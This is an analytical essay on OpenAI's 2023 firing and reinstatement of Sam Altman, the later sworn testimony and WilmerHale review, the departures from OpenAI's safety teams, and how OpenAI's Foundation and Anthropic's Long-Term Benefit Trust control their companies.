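Altman had to respond under oath in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), an AP story that Fortune carried, quotes him as telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Apart from the answer about the Startup Fund, these replies defend Altman's character or dispute the reason for the firing, and don't address the particular events that Toner described.

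Toner's interview changed the tone of some of Fortune's coverage. Meyer wrote that the board's silence had made Altman look like the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs", but that if her allegations were true, the firing no longer surprised him. Hetzner still called Toner a ringleader of a "coup", but thought similar accusations from the safety researcher Jan Leike and the actress Scarlett Johansson made hers harder to dismiss as sour grapes. Leike had complained about resources promised to his team and Johansson about a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers, so neither complaint was evidence of what Altman had told his directors.

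### Why the board fired Altman

Fortune's first explanation for the firing was ideological. The day after it, Lichtenberg and Ivanova described a split in the AI industry between "accelerationists", who expect huge economic gains from AI and want them soon, and "doomers", who fear that it could threaten humanity's existence. They placed Altman among the accelerationists and suggested, as "one leading early theory", that the directors may have thought he was straying from OpenAI's mission.

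There was some evidence that safety concerns contributed to the firing. A Bloomberg source with direct knowledge said that Altman and the board had clashed over the pace of development and how to reduce harm, and employees had told the New York Times that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about new products. A profile of Murati in Fortune (2023), published the same day, reported that safety was "central" to the firing, but it too relied on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

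OpenAI's management contradicted the theory that weekend, when Lightcap ruled out anything related to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" in a memo to staff. Lightcap was an executive, not a director, so he may not have known all the board's reasons. But Toner said much the same in December. Robison reported her denial but still wrote in the same article that caution about AGI "appeared to be at the core of the clash".

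#### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, which attributed Altman's firing to a loss of trust between him and the previous board. The summary ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers and business partners. That list does not include statements to the board, which Toner had complained about. OpenAI therefore could not refute her by citing the review, since she and the lawyers agreed that trust was the problem.

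WilmerHale backed several of MacLellan's criticisms. It found that the directors acted in a hurry, did not warn important stakeholders, did not make a full inquiry and did not give Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. But the firm concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, although his conduct "did not mandate removal".

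In Fortune's report on the review, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) misread that last phrase. She wrote that the lawyers had found that the board "should not have fired Altman", but they had found only that it did not have to. Gerut also reported that Brockman was rejoining the board, whereas OpenAI's announcement names only Altman. She left out Taylor's remark to reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", which OODA Loop (2024) quotes.

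OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check what the lawyers concluded about each complaint. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should be removed would have been awkward for them. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

#### The sworn testimony

The deposition and the 2026 trial revealed much more about what the directors had been told. Sutskever had sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. In one of his examples, Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

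The evidence was thinner than 52 pages might suggest. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and never checked it with Lightcap. He suggested other people for the directors to interview but did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Yoler had made nearly the same criticism of the board's experience three days after the firing.

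Murati testified from first-hand knowledge that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). A section of Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, but he relied on Murati for it, so both accounts come from one witness. Murati's broader concern was that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

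Murati had made some of these complaints long before the crisis. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which she objected to constant changes of priority and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly. She apparently gave it to him at the time, so she is unlikely to have invented her criticisms after leaving OpenAI to run a competing company.

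Murati's part in the firing is less clear. In March 2024 she said that she had only told the board what she had already told Altman, and that she "fought the actions aggressively", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). Toner testified that Murati's information had been a significant factor in the decision, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Both accounts could be true, since someone can report a problem without wanting the chief executive fired. But Murati had supplied much of the directors' written evidence, and she was the first to sign the staff letter complaining that they had produced none.

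Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien reported that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also doubted that the board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

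The "doomer" theory therefore got the immediate cause wrong, but safety did matter. Two of the alleged falsehoods were about safety procedures, and Sutskever considered Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported. During the crisis Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". The directors most likely acted because they did not trust what Altman told them, and thought such untrustworthiness especially dangerous in someone building powerful AI. By September 2024 Fortune (2024) had reached a similar conclusion, writing that a "safety-first board" had lost trust in his candour.

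Sutskever also said that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Because they came after the firing, they are poor evidence of why the board fired Altman, but they make Skeet's worry about Toner's divided loyalties look more serious.

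All four witnesses against Altman had a personal interest in the dispute. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, Murati ran a competitor, and Sutskever had started his own AI company, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI and could lose money by damaging it. Still, they agreed on the main point under oath, and some of their complaints dated from before the firing. The verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were about OpenAI's founding mission.

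### Murati's statement of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Murati discussed the crisis at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, says she told the audience that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. But it quotes her as saying that she realised the decision could be catastrophic and acted quickly, and that she believed OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* also reports that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement. The difference is small, since she helped to bring Altman back.

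Her statement is good evidence that the firing put OpenAI in danger, which supports MacLellan's and Pozner's criticisms of how the board carried it out. It does not show that Altman had been honest with the directors. A month earlier, the court had heard Murati's testimony that he had not been honest with her, and at the conference she avoided a question on whether she still trusted him.

It also does not show that the collapse was inevitable once the board had acted. Murati was the interim chief executive, and her choices affected whether the staff would stay. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told employees what she had told the board, more of them might have accepted the decision, though by then many also had a share sale to lose. Looking back, Murati said she would have pushed for more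 information, more transparency and a better transition plan. She did not directly say whether things had turned out well, according to *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026).

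## What the crisis meant for safety-minded boards

In November 2023, three Fortune writers predicted where the crisis would lead. Aspan expected the nonprofit's interests to lose out to the business. Hetzner expected OpenAI to come under Microsoft's "de-facto control" and, citing Jason Schloetzer, warned that OpenAI could lose staff who cared about its original mission. Kahn thought investors would examine Anthropic more closely, because people with no financial stake also had a say over its board. Three years later, the warning about staff and Kahn's forecast have held up better than the other two.

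### Who controls OpenAI

A week after Altman's return, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, cited a report by The Information that neither Microsoft nor the venture firms would get a seat on the enlarged board. Meyer thought this might be good for safety but would prolong the tension behind the crisis. Metz confirmed that evening that Microsoft would get only a nonvoting observer.

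The nonprofit came closer to losing control in 2024. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that Altman told staff the business would no longer answer to the nonprofit, partly because this would appeal to investors. That would have proved Aspan right, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company in the 2025 restructuring. California's attorney general approved the deal on condition that the Foundation continue to operate as a genuine charity.

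The Foundation's ordinary shares give it about 26% of OpenAI. A special Class N share gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% and still choose the directors.

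The Foundation may also be better off financially. By Schizer's figures, the old terms gave the nonprofit $6 billion of the first $275 billion in profits. Even if it had received every dollar after that, total profits would have had to reach about $364 billion for it to match the $95 billion or so that a 26% share would bring. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's 2026 share sale, the Foundation's stake is worth roughly $220 billion on paper. But it gave up its claim to nearly all the profits if OpenAI becomes vastly profitable.

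Aspan's forecast therefore looks mostly wrong about formal control and probably wrong about money. But a charity's main interest is its mission, and the Foundation's legal powers protect that mission only if its directors are willing to use them against the business.

Bracy's commentary, written with Orson Aguilar, is a campaigners' opinion. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. They argue that no charity has ever taken a company it controls public, and that shareholders would face undisclosed conflicts of interest and unresolved legal questions. The Foundation must put its mission above the share price, and OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". The coalition asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's stock-market listing until the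 company disclosed these risks.

This argument is addressed to a regulator that protects investors, so it presents the nonprofit's power as a danger to shareholders. The undefined phrase is also a problem for the mission, because the Foundation could claim that almost any product launch is a safety decision, and management could claim that a particular launch is not one.

Altman gave something close to an answer in a September 2026 interview with Shontell. Sataua (2026), in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, quotes him defending OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" because the company must sometimes act against its shareholders' interests. He said that if AI development had to slow down, he would tell investors so, and that this was "not a hard decision". He also thought it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Altman accepts the campaigners' point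 that investors could lose money for the mission. But he was describing what he would do, and the Foundation's powers matter most when its directors disagree with the chief executive.

### Microsoft after the crisis

Fortune's later reporting contradicts Hetzner's forecast about Microsoft. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, reports that the firing left Nadella shaken and looking for a hedge. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, along with the technical staff of his start-up Inflection, in a $650 million deal. But Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prohibited it from training models above a certain size, so Suleyman's group could build only small ones. The first general-purpose model the group tested in public, in August 2025, ranked well down the leaderboards. If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it would presumably have removed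 that restriction much sooner.

The 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft a 27% stake but ended its exclusive arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI can now buy computing power from other companies, and Microsoft can build its own large models and sell models from OpenAI's competitors. Microsoft has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It loses access to OpenAI's technology in 2032, and Suleyman thinks his team needs two to three years to catch up with the leading labs.

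Kahn also describes weak sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Fewer than 4.5% of the 450 million Microsoft 365 customers pay for it, and a year after Suleyman's arrival the consumer version had levelled off at about 20 million weekly users, while ChatGPT was on its way to 900 million. These figures show that Microsoft fell behind in AI products, but they are poor evidence about its influence over OpenAI. The end of exclusivity matters more, because Kahn's 2023 argument relied heavily on OpenAI having no other source of computing power.

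Microsoft did very well financially. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, Microsoft's stake is worth about $230 billion, nearly 18 times the $13 billion it committed and far above its original $92 billion profit cap. Microsoft's cloud business was growing by 40% a year in March 2026.

### The departures from OpenAI's safety teams

Schloetzer told Hetzner that OpenAI's employees might now have to "pick one side or the other", the mission or the money. In the worst case, some of the best would follow Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic.

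Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI's workforce grew from fewer than 800 at the time of the crisis to almost 1,800 ten months later. Many of the newcomers came from large technology companies and worked in areas such as sales and product management. But a lot of the people who worried most about advanced AI left, and two prominent ones, Jan Leike and the cofounder John Schulman, joined Anthropic.

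*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) was Fortune's most important report on this. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got anything close to that. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

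One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. On the loosest reading, OpenAI had not yet missed its deadline, but it is hard to see how the company could have kept the promise after disbanding the team.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the effect of the crisis. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, which fits Leike's public complaint that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Sutskever never came back to work after Altman returned, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning, so the crisis probably made an existing shortage worse. According to the sources, Murati helped decide on the refusals, so the blame does not belong to Altman alone.

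All of Kahn's sources were anonymous. They feared losing their jobs or their stakes in the company, and OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their stakes if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike. They wrote that OpenAI must "keep elevating our safety work", and they put more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones.

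The best-known figure on safety staff departures, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at the company. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, thought those who left had been "individually giving up". He had started to think about leaving before the crisis, but the removal of three safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal" for him. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record on "the most capable and safest AI systems".

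Fortune's later articles stretched this estimate to cover more people. By October, Kahn and colleagues were writing that nearly half of OpenAI's "safety researchers" had resigned, and Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of its "safety-focused staff" had gone. Neither article gives a new source for the number. Kokotajlo had counted only people working on AGI, and Goldman noted that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its existing products. She added that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li considered fears about AGI overblown, so the departures would presumably trouble them less.

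Kahn and colleagues also investigated how OpenAI tested its models. Their anonymous sources said that safety teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, which OpenAI had timed for the day before a Google event. Some staff worked more than 20 hours a day. The preliminary assessment was that the model was safe to launch, but one source said a researcher later found that it might exceed OpenAI's own limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI denied that competition had set the date and blamed the later result on a flaw in the tests. The disagreement about the test result is hard to settle from outside, but OpenAI did not dispute the nine days in its reply, as Fortune reported it.

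Meyer reported that OpenAI was breaking up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 as its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage complained of limits on what he could publish and said that no leading lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI wished him well and offered to fund his work. The mission alignment team, which promoted OpenAI's founding purpose inside the company, lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the seven members moved to other teams. Later that year OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team, and The Next Web reported that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

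Brockman told reporters that the latest change meant "deeper integration" of safety with model development, according to CTech. That is possible, since people can continue the same work in a different team. But a separate team with a well-known leader can object more visibly than a few researchers spread across product groups. Schloetzer correctly predicted that the staff would divide over the mission, though the split did not derail OpenAI, as Hetzner had feared it would.

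### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in Delaware whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its registered name is "Anthropic, PBC" (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In 2023 Kahn called it a "B Corporation", which is a company with a private certification for meeting certain social standards. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) uses the correct term.

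The law does not specify who should choose those directors. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a majority of its board, and the trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). The trust holds this power through a single Class T share, which has no economic value. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

In 2023 Kahn described the trustees as experts in AI safety and national security. By October 2026 there were four trustees: a global health executive, a national security specialist, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees may find it harder to challenge managers who could later hire them, though his move was not necessarily improper.

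The trust has the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also reported. In early October it had three directors in place, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong:

- Reed Hastings, cofounder of Netflix
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis
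- Chris Liddell, a former White House official, whom loops counted by process of elimination because Anthropic had not said who appointed him

The fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Counting Kreps, the trust had chosen at least four directors by then.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public added more layers of control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes most of them, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) mentions the share class for employees. Anthropic's Class N shares carry almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N share, which controls the board.

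| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the cofounders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees | Tie-breakers on some matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven cofounders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
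| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Investors did examine this structure, as Kahn had predicted, but the clearest evidence is from 2026 and may have more to do with the share sale than with OpenAI's crisis. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic's legal duty to the public could lead some investors to value the shares less. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, gave Anthropic's governance 8 points but said the score could fall to 5.5 depending on details such as the trust's status. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) shows the subject was still news in November.

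The scrutiny does not seem to have deterred many investors. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion at the listing.

### Whether either body could fire a chief executive for good

The Foundation's Class N share mostly gives it more legal power, which was not enough to keep Altman out in 2023. It does little to stop employees with valuable shares from threatening to leave again if the Foundation's directors removed him. Microsoft might still be able to hire them, because it can use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Altman has also been back on the nonprofit's board since March 2024. The Foundation would have more protection from funders than the old board did, because OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft alone for computing power.

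Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. The directors they choose would have to do it, and four votes out of seven would be enough. But with one seat vacant in early October, the trust's directors had only three votes out of six. The chief executive can normally break a tie, but not in a vote on his own job, where he has a conflict of interest. The three would have needed a vote from either his sister, Daniela Amodei, or Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had elected.

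The funders would have trouble reversing such a decision. Amazon and Google have almost no votes, and Anthropic has raised money from several large companies. Nolan (2026) reports commitments of up to $40 billion from Google, $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so no single investor could cut off its cash as Nadella might have done to OpenAI. But Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power and would still need its suppliers.

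The trust looks weaker against the staff. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the cofounders and employees together to overrule the trust. If Anthropic's employees backed Amodei as OpenAI's backed Altman, they might not need to threaten to resign. A dismissal would probably last only if the trustees persuaded some of the founders or much of the staff that it was justified. OpenAI's directors barely tried to do this.

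This would change once enough of the founders have left. Their Class F share disappears when fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to KSL, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for shareholders to replace them quickly. The trust would therefore have a better chance of removing a later chief executive than of removing Dario Amodei.
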